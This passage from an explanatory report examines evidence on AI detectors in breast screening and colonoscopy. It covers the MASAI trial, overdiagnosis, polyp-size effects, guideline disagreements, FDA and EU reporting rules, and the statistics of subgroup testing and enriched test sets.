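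The first published analysis covered about 80,000 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI against 5.1 without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The later analysis of all the women found 6.4 against 5.0, or 29% more cancers, according to Sánchez. Only seven more women had false alarms with AI. Healthcare in Europe's *AI enhances breast cancer screening performance* separates invasive cancers, which have spread into the surrounding breast tissue, from in situ cancers, whose abnormal cells are still confined to where they began, usually a milk duct.

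The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), added two years of follow-up. The table combines the counts. The confidence intervals for the subgroups are calculated from those counts, and those for the two totals come from the trial's papers.

| | With AI (53,043 women) | Standard (52,872 women) | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
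|---|---|---|---|
| **Found at screening** | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Invasive | 270 | 217 | 1.24 (1.04–1.48) |
| In situ | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03–2.20) |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 (0.62–1.14) |
| Larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 | 0.79 (0.52–1.21) |
| Non-luminal A | 43 | 59 | 0.73 (0.49–1.08) |

Luminal A is the type of invasive breast cancer with the best outlook. The non-luminal A group contains the more aggressive types, including luminal B and triple-negative cancers (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

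The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common when one radiologist, helped by software, did most of the reading. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so AI-supported screening narrowly met that limit. That is a good result for a method that needs 44% fewer readings.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on the journal's press release, reports that AI-supported screening reduces diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more (p = 0.41), so this is not evidence that AI prevents interval cancers. Every subgroup also shows a reduction, with the largest among the aggressive types, but all of their confidence intervals include no difference.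 Gommers and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive.

A bigger trial might settle it. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years. If that trial compared two equal groups, and interval cancers were as common as in MASAI, it could only just detect a true reduction of 12%, because the confidence interval for the ratio would be about 0.78 to 0.99.

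In MASAI, sensitivity was higher with AI than without it for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers. Gommers and colleagues calculate sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers. Overall, it was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031). For invasive cancers, it was 78.3% (270 of 345) with AI and 70.9% (217 of 306) without. For in situ cancers, it was 90.7% (68 of 75) with AI and 91.8% (45 of 49) without, although screening found 51% more of them in the AI group.

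A missed cancer lowers this kind of sensitivity only if it comes to light before the next round. In situ cancers seldom cause a lump, so most of those that radiologists overlooked in the standard group never entered the calculation. Detecting extra in situ cancers can therefore raise overall sensitivity without preventing any interval cancers. This effect is small in MASAI, where the AI group's sensitivity would have been 79.3% instead of 80.5% without the 23 extra in situ cancers.

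The MASAI trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Trials that used AI in other ways have found smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) compares MASAI with a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists (4% more cancers) and a Korean one in which AI helped a single radiologist (13.8% more). The pooled figure is 13% more cancers, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The review advises against using this figure because the three trials were designed to answer different questions.

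### Overdiagnosis and the extra in situ cancers

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She may have unnecessary surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry, and no one can tell afterwards that she was overdiagnosed, because no one can know how a treated cancer would have developed. An independent British panel put the chance of overdiagnosis at perhaps 1% for a woman in the national programme, according to AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening*.

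Overdiagnosis is a common concern with in situ cancer, because some cases become invasive and others never do. A single detection rate gives equal weight to a harmless in situ cancer and a dangerous invasive one. In MASAI, detection rose 29% overall, with 24% more invasive cancers and 51% more in situ ones. Colonoscopy trials have the same problem with low-risk polyps.

The gap between 24% and 51% is uncertain. The in situ figure is based on 68 and 45 cases, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in three. But 23 of the 76 extra cancers (30%) were in situ, compared with 17% of the cancers found by standard reading.

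Those who see the extra cases as a benefit point out that many of the additional in situ cancers were, as Healthcare in Europe reports, of the more severe kind, which is more likely to become invasive. The radiologist Daniel Kopans, a critic of high estimates of overdiagnosis, argues in AuntMinnie's *Kopans* that removing in situ cancers should lead to fewer invasive ones later. Most of MASAI's extra cancers were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, interprets this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

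That last inference is weaker than it looks, because a small, node-negative cancer could be a dangerous tumour caught early or a slow-growing, harmless one. Danish figures are ambiguous in the same way. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that after Denmark's programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, and the share of tumours up to 1 cm rose from 36.6% to 44.9%. If those shares apply to all the cancers found, the rate of larger tumours hardly changed (4.4 and 4.5 per 1,000). Nearly all of the gain was in small tumours, and their size doesn't show whether finding them helped anyone.

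Because MASAI assigned women to its two groups at random, both should have had about the same number of cancers. By the end of follow-up, however, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Chance would produce a gap that wide only about one time in 45. Most of the 65 extra diagnoses are therefore either cancers found earlier than they would have been or cancers that would never have come to light. The drop of 14 invasive interval cancers, if real, would account for only part of the 53 extra invasive cancers found at screening. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, the standard group should catch up at later screening rounds. A gap that persisted for many years would point to overdiagnosis.

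If all 23 extra in situ cancers were harmless and the same excess recurred at every round, it would amount to 0.04% of women per round, or about 0.8% over the 18 rounds that a woman screened every two years from 40 to 74 would attend. This rough worst case would nearly double the British panel's estimate of 1%. The real figure is very likely lower, because many of the extra cases were severe and a more sensitive method should find its largest excess the first time it is used. As Sánchez notes, MASAI was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

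Estimates of overdiagnosis from ordinary screening also disagree, partly because researchers differ on whether to count in situ cancers. The estimates depend too on how long researchers follow women after their last screening and how they allow for earlier diagnosis, as AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* explains in covering an English study of some 57,000 women with breast cancer. If an AI trial reported its extra in situ cancers by grade, readers could apply whichever definition they prefer.

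Grade also affects what happens to the patient. Researchers began four trials (COMET, LORIS, LORD and LORETTA) to test whether doctors can safely monitor low-risk in situ cancers instead of removing them. The safer monitoring proves, the less harm a detector does by finding more of these cancers.

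## Colonoscopy: a higher detection rate and the growths behind it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining. The doctor usually removes them on the spot. Some polyps are adenomas, which can slowly turn into cancer, but many others never will. Detectors analyse the video as the camera moves and mark suspected polyps on the screen. Dozens of randomised trials have tested these detectors, and most report the adenoma detection rate (ADR) as their headline figure. Like the extra in situ cancers in the MASAI trial, the extra growths behind a higher rate may include many that would never have harmed anyone.

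### Why the detection rate came to stand for quality

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Unlike sensitivity, it needs no reference standard, so a hospital can calculate it from its own records without knowing how many adenomas its doctors missed.

ADR is a trusted measure because studies have linked it to later cancers. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* (2026) cites a Polish study of interval cancers, those diagnosed between one colonoscopy and the next. Patients of endoscopists with an ADR below 11% had about 11 times the risk of patients whose endoscopists reached 20% or more. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 87 times, so the study shows that patients of endoscopists with low ADRs are at higher risk, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. In another large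 study, described in *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* (2026), each extra percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer.

Cross, Robbins and colleagues (2022), in *Higher Adenoma Detection Rates at Screening*, found a similar link in a British trial of sigmoidoscopy, which examines only the lower bowel. The trial screened 40,085 people at 13 centres and followed them for a median of 17 years. European standards now set a minimum ADR of 25% for endoscopists, and American standards set a minimum of 35%.

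The ADR counts each patient once, whether the doctor finds one 3 mm adenoma or five large ones. Software can therefore raise the ADR only by helping the doctor find an adenoma in a patient where they would otherwise have found none. These patients' adenomas are likely to be few and small.

The ADR also depends on who the patients are. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 randomised trials, in which the ADR without software ranged from 8% in a Chinese trial to 80% in an American one.

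### The growths that the rate combines

Researchers divide polyps in several ways:

- **Size:** diminutive (5 mm or less), small (6 to 9 mm) and large (10 mm or more). Large adenomas are the most likely to become cancer.
- **Advanced adenoma:** an adenoma that is at least 10 mm across or has certain worrying features under the microscope.
- **Shape:** flat (non-polypoid) growths are harder to see than ones that bulge into the bowel.
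- **Sessile serrated lesions:** usually flat, pale growths that lead to cancer by a different route from adenomas.

Shinozaki and colleagues estimate that 15–20% of colorectal cancers arise through the serrated route. Serrated lesions are not adenomas, so finding them does not raise the ADR, and an endoscopist with a good ADR could still have a poor serrated detection rate. In *Sessile Serrated Lesion Detection Rate and Colorectal Cancer Risk and Mortality*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 328,416 colonoscopies in California. The quarter with the highest serrated detection rates had a 31% lower risk of later colorectal cancer than the quarter with the lowest.

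### What the trials found

Shinozaki and colleagues' analysis covers 38,986 patients, but it compares products and includes only adenomas and serrated lesions. For advanced growths and harmless polyps, the best source is a 2024 meta-analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, which pooled 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients. The table combines its results as reported in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (2025) and in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), the position statement of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE). The pooled ratios and the percentages weight the trials differently, so they do not match exactly.

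| | Without software | With software | Effect of software (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adenoma (ADR) | 36.7% | 44.7% | ratio 1.21 (1.15–1.28) |
| Patients with an advanced growth | 11.5% | 12.7% | ratio 1.16 (1.02–1.32) |
| Patients with a harmless (non-neoplastic) polyp | 28.8% | 34.0% | ratio 1.11 (1.04–1.19) |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.22 more (0.16–0.28) |
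| Share of adenomas missed | 35.3% | 16.1% | ratio 0.47 (0.36–0.60) |
| Inspection time, minutes | 9.68 | 10.33 | 0.53 more (0.30–0.77) |

The miss rates come from trials in which each patient had two colonoscopies in a row, and adenomas found only on the second counted as missed by the first. By these rates, software raised sensitivity from about 65% to 84%. Both figures are somewhat too high, because the trials could not count adenomas missed both times.

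Among 100 patients, doctors using the software find an adenoma in about eight more, an advanced growth in one more and a harmless polyp in five more. They usually remove the harmless polyps too, because they often cannot be sure what a polyp is until a pathologist has examined it.

Far fewer patients have advanced growths than adenomas, so the small absolute gain in advanced growths does not by itself show that software is poor at finding them. The relative gains were 21% for adenomas and 16% for advanced growths, and the intervals overlap widely.

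Counting growths instead of patients gives a less favourable result. Bretthauer and colleagues report 0.12 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy without software and 0.13 with it, while all adenomas rose from 0.65 to 0.87 (a slightly different baseline from the table's). Advanced adenomas made up about 18% of the adenomas found without software but only about 5% of the extra ones found with it. ACP Gastroenterology's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) bases its headline on the count per colonoscopy, which did not differ significantly between the two groups. A small true gain would fit both results.

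The largest single trial found almost no difference. It randomised 3,213 people whose stool test had found blood, and doctors found an advanced growth in 34.8% of those examined with software and 34.6% of those examined without it, according to HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate*. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points fewer to 3.5 points more, which rules out a relative gain of 16% (5.5 points) in patients like these.

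Trials are also unblinded, since the endoscopist can see whether the software is on and may look harder when it is. Shinozaki and colleagues found that the gain in ADR persisted when they included only trials in which inspection time did not differ significantly, and when they excluded trials whose authors had ties to manufacturers. ADR was higher with the software in 42 of the 48 trials they analyzed.

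### Most of the extra polyps are tiny

*Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026) pooled 13 trials, with 4,156 patients, that counted polyps by size. The gain in polyps per patient, expressed as a standardised mean difference (a measure like Cohen's d), was 0.21 (0.07 to 0.35) for polyps of 5 mm or less, 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) for those of 6 to 9 mm, and 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) for larger ones. These counts include harmless polyps. At least one author works for a company whose detector was among the eight tested, though leaving that product out changed little.

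The intervals for the two larger sizes look too narrow. With 4,156 patients, a standardised difference should have a 95% interval of at least ±0.06 (1.96 × √(4/4,156)). For large polyps, that would allow a true value of up to 0.07, which is about what a 20% rise would produce if patients average 0.12 large polyps each and the counts vary at random. The analysis therefore cannot show that software helps proportionally less with large polyps. The figures may instead be plain differences in polyps per patient, which would explain the narrow intervals. In that case, almost 90% of the extra polyps were 5 mm or smaller.

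A trial in high-risk patients, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), found the same pattern for adenomas alone. Software raised the number of diminutive adenomas found per colonoscopy from 0.75 to 0.91, a ratio of 1.22 (1.03 to 1.43), but made no significant difference for larger ones. The ratio for flat adenomas was also 1.22, but its interval (0.99 to 1.49) just includes 1, which would mean no effect.

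### Flat and serrated growths

The ADR can also miss a benefit. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* describes a trial of 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. The ADR was 38.4% with software and 37.7% without, and both groups averaged 0.66 adenomas per colonoscopy. Serrated lesions averaged 0.30 per colonoscopy with software and 0.19 without, or about 75 lesions versus 47. The evidence for this difference, a secondary outcome, is weak (p = 0.049).

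The trial reported in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026) found the opposite tendency. Doctors detected 0.09 serrated lesions per examination with the software and 0.13 without it, a difference of −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.01). The adenoma detection rate barely changed.

Pooled analyses also disagree. Shinozaki and colleagues found higher serrated lesion detection rates with two products, ENDO-AID (ratio 1.36, 1.03–1.79) and GI Genius (1.25, 1.08–1.46). *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) contrasts this with another analysis of 48 trials, which found that no product significantly improved detection of serrated lesions or advanced adenomas.

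The strongest result in software's favour comes from EAGLE, a trial of a detector that runs on remote servers (*A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia*). Doctors using it found about twice as many large adenomas, and 0.05 large flat polyps per colonoscopy compared with 0.01 without it. The researchers suggest that doctors rarely overlook large bulging polyps but often overlook flat ones, which leaves room for software to help. This is plausible, but the flat polyp counts are small, at one to five per 100 patients, and the doubling is far above the pooled gain of 16% in patients with an advanced growth. Another trial would have to repeat the result before it could be treated as typical.

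### Does it matter which growths make up the gain?

Supporters of the software rely on the link between ADR and later cancer. If each percentage point cuts interval cancers by 3%, an eight-point gain would cut them by about a fifth. The Czech review also reports that when an endoscopist's ADR improves, patients' later risk of cancer and death falls, which is better evidence than comparing different doctors. Software also halves the share of adenomas that doctors miss, and a diminutive adenoma could still become dangerous over many years.

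Sceptics doubt that raising the ADR with software prevents as much cancer as raising it by the same amount through skill. An endoscopist with a high ADR probably cleans the bowel well, looks behind its folds and notices flat growths. The software can mark growths only in the parts of the bowel that the doctor brings into view. If the extra adenomas it finds are mostly tiny, an eight-point rise in ADR could reduce cancer much less than the older studies suggest.

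No trial has measured cancer or deaths, so the guideline panels used a simulation by Halvorsen and colleagues. It followed 100,000 imaginary people aged 60 to 69 for ten years and assigned cancer risks from an observational study of endoscopists' detection rates. The supporters' main assumption is thus built into the model. Its results per 10,000 people were:

| | Without software | With software |
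|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancers | 82 | 71 |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 |
| Extra follow-up colonoscopies | | 635 |

That is about 58 extra colonoscopies for each cancer prevented and 318 for each death prevented. The simulation predicted no increase in bleeding or perforation. But if tiny adenomas contribute less to cancer than was assumed in the simulation, patients would still have the extra colonoscopies, but fewer would avoid cancer.

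Much of this burden comes from follow-up rules under which doctors call patients back for adenomas that would once have been missed. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) has called for reassessing follow-up intervals as software finds more polyps. If doctors stopped bringing back patients with one or two tiny adenomas, the burden of finding those adenomas would fall sharply. That change would require results by size and type, since the ADR alone does not identify patients who have only tiny growths.

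### Three panels and one body of evidence

In March 2025, three expert panels reached different conclusions from this evidence. ESGE weakly recommended the software, a panel for the British medical journal BMJ weakly recommended against it, and AGA made no recommendation.

The ESGE panel voted 13 to 6 in favour. Bretthauer and colleagues explain that the majority put more weight on the chance of avoiding cancer and death than on extra follow-up, anxiety and overdiagnosis. The minority thought the benefits too small to justify those burdens. The recommendation covers only screening and follow-up of earlier polyps, not patients with symptoms.

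In *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, the BMJ panel also considered patients with symptoms. According to esanum's *New guideline*, the panel concluded that most well-informed patients would probably decline the software because the benefit is very uncertain and extra colonoscopies are likely.

Both panels therefore based their advice on what patients would want, without studies of it. Bretthauer and colleagues state that both panels inferred patients' preferences and that the BMJ panel found no relevant research on them. *Same evidence but different recommendations* (2025) notes that the ESGE panel had only clinicians, whereas the BMJ panel included patients and specialists in research methods. AGA's panel had clinicians and methods specialists but no patients. Panel membership may explain part of the disagreement, but three panels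 are too few to show it.

In *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, AGA made no recommendation for or against CADe because the evidence on cancer and deaths was of very low certainty. It does accept the ADR as an important stand-in for those outcomes. Shahnaz Sultan, a co-author of the guideline, said in a press release quoted by Patient Care Online (2025) that "AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions" and that a better version would find the truly difficult ones. "Low-risk" describes the extra adenomas better than "easy", because doctors working alone missed about a third of the adenomas in the two-colonoscopy trials, and being hard to notice did not make those adenomas dangerous.

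A fourth panel has yet to report. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) invited comments on draft guidance until 5 July 2026, but reviewers had to accept a non-disclosure agreement, so the draft's conclusions are not public. According to ASGE (2026), the draft considers advanced adenomas, serrated lesions and cancers separately, alongside the ADR, and draws on both randomised trials and results from everyday practice.

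## What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The colonoscopy panels could consider only published trial results. Regulators can demand more, because a manufacturer needs their permission to sell a detector. Current rules push manufacturers to break down their results, mostly by type of patient and type of lesion. None of the main texts lists subtlety as a way to group results or sets a minimum number of lesions per group.

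### US rules for detectors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews detectors before they go on sale, usually through a 510(k) submission. In it, the manufacturer shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, called the predicate.

Only some of these requirements are legally binding. US federal regulations (eCFR) include a binding rule for software that marks possible breast cancers on mammograms or nodules on chest radiographs. The test set must include enough cases from each of the "important cohorts" to estimate performance in that cohort with a confidence interval. The product's labelling must also summarise results by relevant traits, and the rule gives lesion characteristics and stage of disease as examples.

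Software that only marks nodules on CT falls under a different regulation, which has no such requirement, so results by stratum are only recommended for these products. Software that both finds and classifies lesions falls under a third regulation, dated June 2025, with its own binding cohort rule. Its labelling examples include patient demographics and medical history, but not lesion characteristics or stage of disease. These are only examples, so a manufacturer could still report results by lesion size.

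In guidance issued in 2012 and last revised in September 2022, FDA recommends that manufacturers report results by lesion size, type, shape and location, by stage of disease and by scanning method, all with confidence intervals. Subtlety is not on the list, although a manufacturer could count it as a relevant trait. The guidance mentions difficulty only in connection with choosing test cases, where manufacturers may add images with findings "known to challenge clinicians".

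Several other recommendations address problems that affected the tests of nodule detectors:

- Manufacturers should show how sensitivity changes with the rule for matching marks to lesions. Soliman's 15 mm limit and LUNA16's much stricter one can give very different results.
- If experts drew up the reference standard, the analysis should allow for their disagreement, for example by recalculating the results with different members of the panel.
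- False-positive rates should come separately from patients with and without abnormalities.
- A manufacturer that reuses test cases should report the old and new cases separately, because a better result on the old ones suggests that the developers have tuned the software to them.

FDA can still rely on an overall figure when deciding how much testing a new version needs. It may not require a new reader study, in which doctors read cases with and without the software, if the manufacturer tests the new version and the predicate (the already marketed device it is compared with) on the same cases. The new version might qualify if it finds more lesions without adding false positives and its marks are in reasonably similar places to the predicate's.

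The invented detector found 855 of 900 obvious lesions and 40 of 100 subtle ones. Suppose a new version finds 875 obvious lesions but only 28 subtle ones, all of which the old version also found. Its total rises from 895 to 903, so its average sensitivity improves, but it misses 30% of the subtle lesions that the old version found. Comparing the two versions' marks might not reveal the loss, because those 12 lesions are just over 1% of the old version's correct marks, but a table of sensitivity by subtlety would.

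### The 2025 draft on AI devices

In January 2025 the FDA proposed broader advice for all medical devices that use AI, in the draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft warns of hidden stratification, in which good results in some subgroups can mask poor ones in others if the manufacturer evaluates only the whole population.

The draft recommends analysing results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital and equipment. It also recommends that labelling cover important subgroups, such as those defined by disease severity, and give results for them at each threshold the user can choose.

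FDA also points out that hard cases can be left out of accuracy results. Some devices have a filter that rejects poor-quality images, and an image may be rejected because the case is difficult. In the agency's example, two skin-disease products use the same diagnostic model, but the one with the stricter filter appears more accurate. FDA recommends counting the rejected cases and recalculating the results as if the software had got all of them wrong. If a filter rejects 10% of diseased cases and the software finds 90% of the rest, its sensitivity is 81% under this worst-case assumption.

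These recommendations are not yet official policy, and FDA's page for the draft was still marked "Not for implementation" in March 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. The timetable could slip, as it did for the draft, which FDA had planned to publish by September 2024, according to the law firm note *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (King & Spalding, 2025). Even a final version would be advice, and manufacturers could take another approach that satisfied the law.

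### European law

The Medical Device Regulation, one of two European Union laws that apply to detectors, has been in force for new devices since May 2021. It requires manufacturers to specify which patients their product is for and to show through a clinical evaluation that it performs as intended. It does not list any subgroups for which they must report results separately.

The AI Act of 2024 is more specific about groups of people. It treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as is the case for most diagnostic software. Providers of high-risk systems must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, its performance for the specific groups it is meant for. They must also record accuracy for those groups in the technical documentation and test on sufficiently representative data.

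The Act refers to groups of people, so a company could report results by age and sex without splitting them by lesion size or visibility. Patients with faint cancers are arguably a group too, but the doctor reading the instructions cannot tell in advance which patients belong to it.

These duties do not yet apply to the makers of detectors. The Act as adopted applies them to medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028.

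### Checklists for published studies

Many journals expect researchers to follow a reporting checklist. Three checklists cover most research on detectors and related software.

CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, is the reporting guideline most specific to this field. Under its 2024 update, authors should describe the patients in each part of their data, report performance with a measure of uncertainty, and analyse the cases their model got wrong.

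STARD-AI (2025) adapts STARD, a long-standing checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. The 2015 version of STARD calls for studies to report how severe the disease was among the patients who had it, and which analyses of variation in accuracy were planned and which were added afterwards. A table of severity at least lets readers judge whether the test set was unusually easy.

TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or future outcome, such as software that estimates whether a nodule is cancer. It calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and gives sociodemographic groups as an example.

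None of the three lists lesion difficulty as something to report, so a study could follow any of them and still report a single sensitivity for obvious and barely visible lesions combined.

### What manufacturers publish

Public documents often lack even breakdowns by sex and age. Daniel Windecker and colleagues reviewed 903 FDA-authorised AI devices in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 and found clinical performance studies reported for 505 (56%). Of those 505 devices, 145 (29%) had sex-specific data and 117 (23%) had reports that addressed age groups. These counts do not cover lesion size or severity, so they do not show how often a buyer could find results for small or early lesions.

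The FDA sees a manufacturer's full submission, but the public sees only a summary. A manufacturer may therefore have analyzed results by lesion size even if the summary doesn't include them, but radiologists can't use unpublished results to choose between products.

### How many lesions a stratum needs

One reason for leaving out strata is cost. If a detector's true sensitivity is p and the researchers want a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus d, they need about

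n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

lesions. For a sensitivity of 80% and an interval of plus or minus 10 points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many lesions, about 246. For five grades of subtlety, that makes 310 or 1,230 in total. None of the five JSRT grades reaches even 62, since the largest has 50 nodules.

The hard strata need the most lesions because p(1 − p) is largest at a sensitivity of 50%, where a margin of plus or minus 10 points takes 97 lesions. The formula also assumes that lesions are independent, but one patient often has several, which tend to be found or missed together. According to FDA's draft, ignoring this makes intervals too narrow. A common correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of lesions per patient and r is the correlation between their results. With three lesions per patient and a correlation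 of 0.3, the 62 lesions become about 100.

Finding enough subtle cancers is the harder part. If a tenth of cancers are subtle, researchers who want 62 subtle ones from an ordinary screening programme would need 620 cancers in total. At the detection rate of the AI group in the MASAI trial, 6.4 per 1,000 women, they would have to screen about 97,000 women, nearly as many as the whole trial enrolled.

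FDA does not require a study on that scale. Manufacturers should include enough cases to give an estimate and an interval for each important subset. They need enough for statistical significance in a subset only if they make a specific claim about it, such as better detection of nodules under 6 mm. This is a sensible compromise, but it allows very weak evidence. A subset of ten lesions also gives an estimate and an interval, but the estimate would be about as imprecise as the result for the ten extremely subtle JSRT cancers.

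Results from a small subgroup can also be falsely reassuring. A detector with a true sensitivity of 60% in a subgroup will still find at least eight lesions in about one in six samples of ten.

### Testing many strata

The more strata researchers test, the more likely they are to find a weakness that does not exist. Suppose a detector is equally good on every kind of lesion, and researchers test each stratum for a difference at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among k of them is

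1 − 0.95ᵏ

This comes to 23% for five strata, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A researcher can easily reach twenty by splitting nodules by size, location, texture and subtlety, with five groups for each.

A manufacturer may also be tempted to advertise the strata where its detector did best. Among twenty strata, a mediocre detector will probably look impressive on one or two by luck.

The usual remedy is to name the strata before seeing any results. This fixes the number of tests, which makes a correction possible, and stops anyone from choosing the most flattering or alarming groups afterwards. It does not by itself lower the 40% chance of at least one false alarm, because ten planned tests produce as many false alarms as ten unplanned ones. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with ten strata a result counts only if p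 is below 0.005.

This correction makes studies larger. If a detector finds 90% of one kind of lesion and 80% of another, researchers need about 200 lesions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a significance threshold of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.005, they need about 340. FDA recommends planning a correction when a manufacturer makes claims about several subsets, so manufacturers that want to advertise these results need larger studies.

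The same strictness would be a mistake in a search for dangers, because a tighter threshold makes real weaknesses harder to detect. Missing one can harm patients more than an unnecessary second test burdens the manufacturer. A table that shows every stratum with its interval, and marks which ones the researchers planned, lets readers see possible weaknesses without treating each as established.

Naming strata in advance also cannot catch a group nobody had thought of, such as the unusual bones in the Adelaide hip fracture audit. A finding like that needs to be tested on new images, with the newly discovered group as a planned stratum.

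### Test sets full of hard cases

Subtle lesions are rare, so the most efficient way to get enough of them is to collect them deliberately. The FDA calls this stress testing when the added cases are ones that doctors find difficult. The drawback is that average accuracy is then measured on a mix of patients that no clinic has.

FDA accepts this objection. Its companion guidance on reader studies, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), explains that adding difficult cases can exaggerate a product's benefit if the software helps most with those cases. The JSRT study of Oxipit's software, where faint nodules supplied most of the 14-point average gain, shows how large this effect could be. In a hypothetical clinic where half the nodules are obvious and only a tenth are in grades 1 and 2, the same gains in each grade would average about 6 points.

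The FDA still encourages stress testing because it provides information about important subgroups and allows smaller studies. To separate the two uses of a test set, a report can give the results for each stratum first, then average them, weighting each stratum by its share of the clinic's lesions instead of its share of the test set.

Here is an invented detector, tested on 100 lesions of each of three kinds:

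| | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in the test | 97% | 85% | 52% | |
| Mix in the test set | 33% | 33% | 33% | 78% |
| Mix in clinic A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Mix in clinic B | 40% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

The 78% depends on how the researchers happened to build the test set. Either clinic can replace it with its own figure, and both can see the 52%.

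Reweighting need not make the average less precise. For clinic A, the reweighted average has a 95% interval of about ±2.9 points, while 300 consecutive lesions from that clinic would give about ±3.4. The interval for hard lesions is also much narrower with the enriched set, at ±10 points from 100 cases, while the consecutive set would have only about 30 such cases and an interval of ±18.

The weak point is that a clinic's mix of easy and hard lesions is difficult to measure. Hospital records omit the lesions that doctors overlooked, which are mostly hard ones. Readers also disagree about subtlety, as they did in LIDC-IDRI. If 20% of clinic A's lesions were hard instead of 10%, and 60% were easy, its average sensitivity would be 86% instead of 90%. Reporting the average for several plausible mixes would show how much it depends on the assumed mix.

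Reweighting also assumes that the hard lesions in the test resemble the hard lesions in the clinic. If researchers collected only the faintest examples, they would underestimate sensitivity in that stratum, and reweighting could not correct the error. For a similar reason, the FDA advises against choosing cases by how the device performed on them, because a set of lesions that the software had already found, or already missed, would distort the results within each stratum.

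Doctors' behaviour is harder to adjust for. Doctors in a study may notice that far more of the images than usual show disease, and look harder or report more findings. Their sensitivity in each stratum then differs from what it would be in ordinary practice.

FDA suggests that a good study might report results for both an enriched set and consecutive patients from each hospital. The results from consecutive patients can be used to check the reweighted average. If the two differ widely, either the assumed mix of cases is wrong or the hard cases in the test were not typical.
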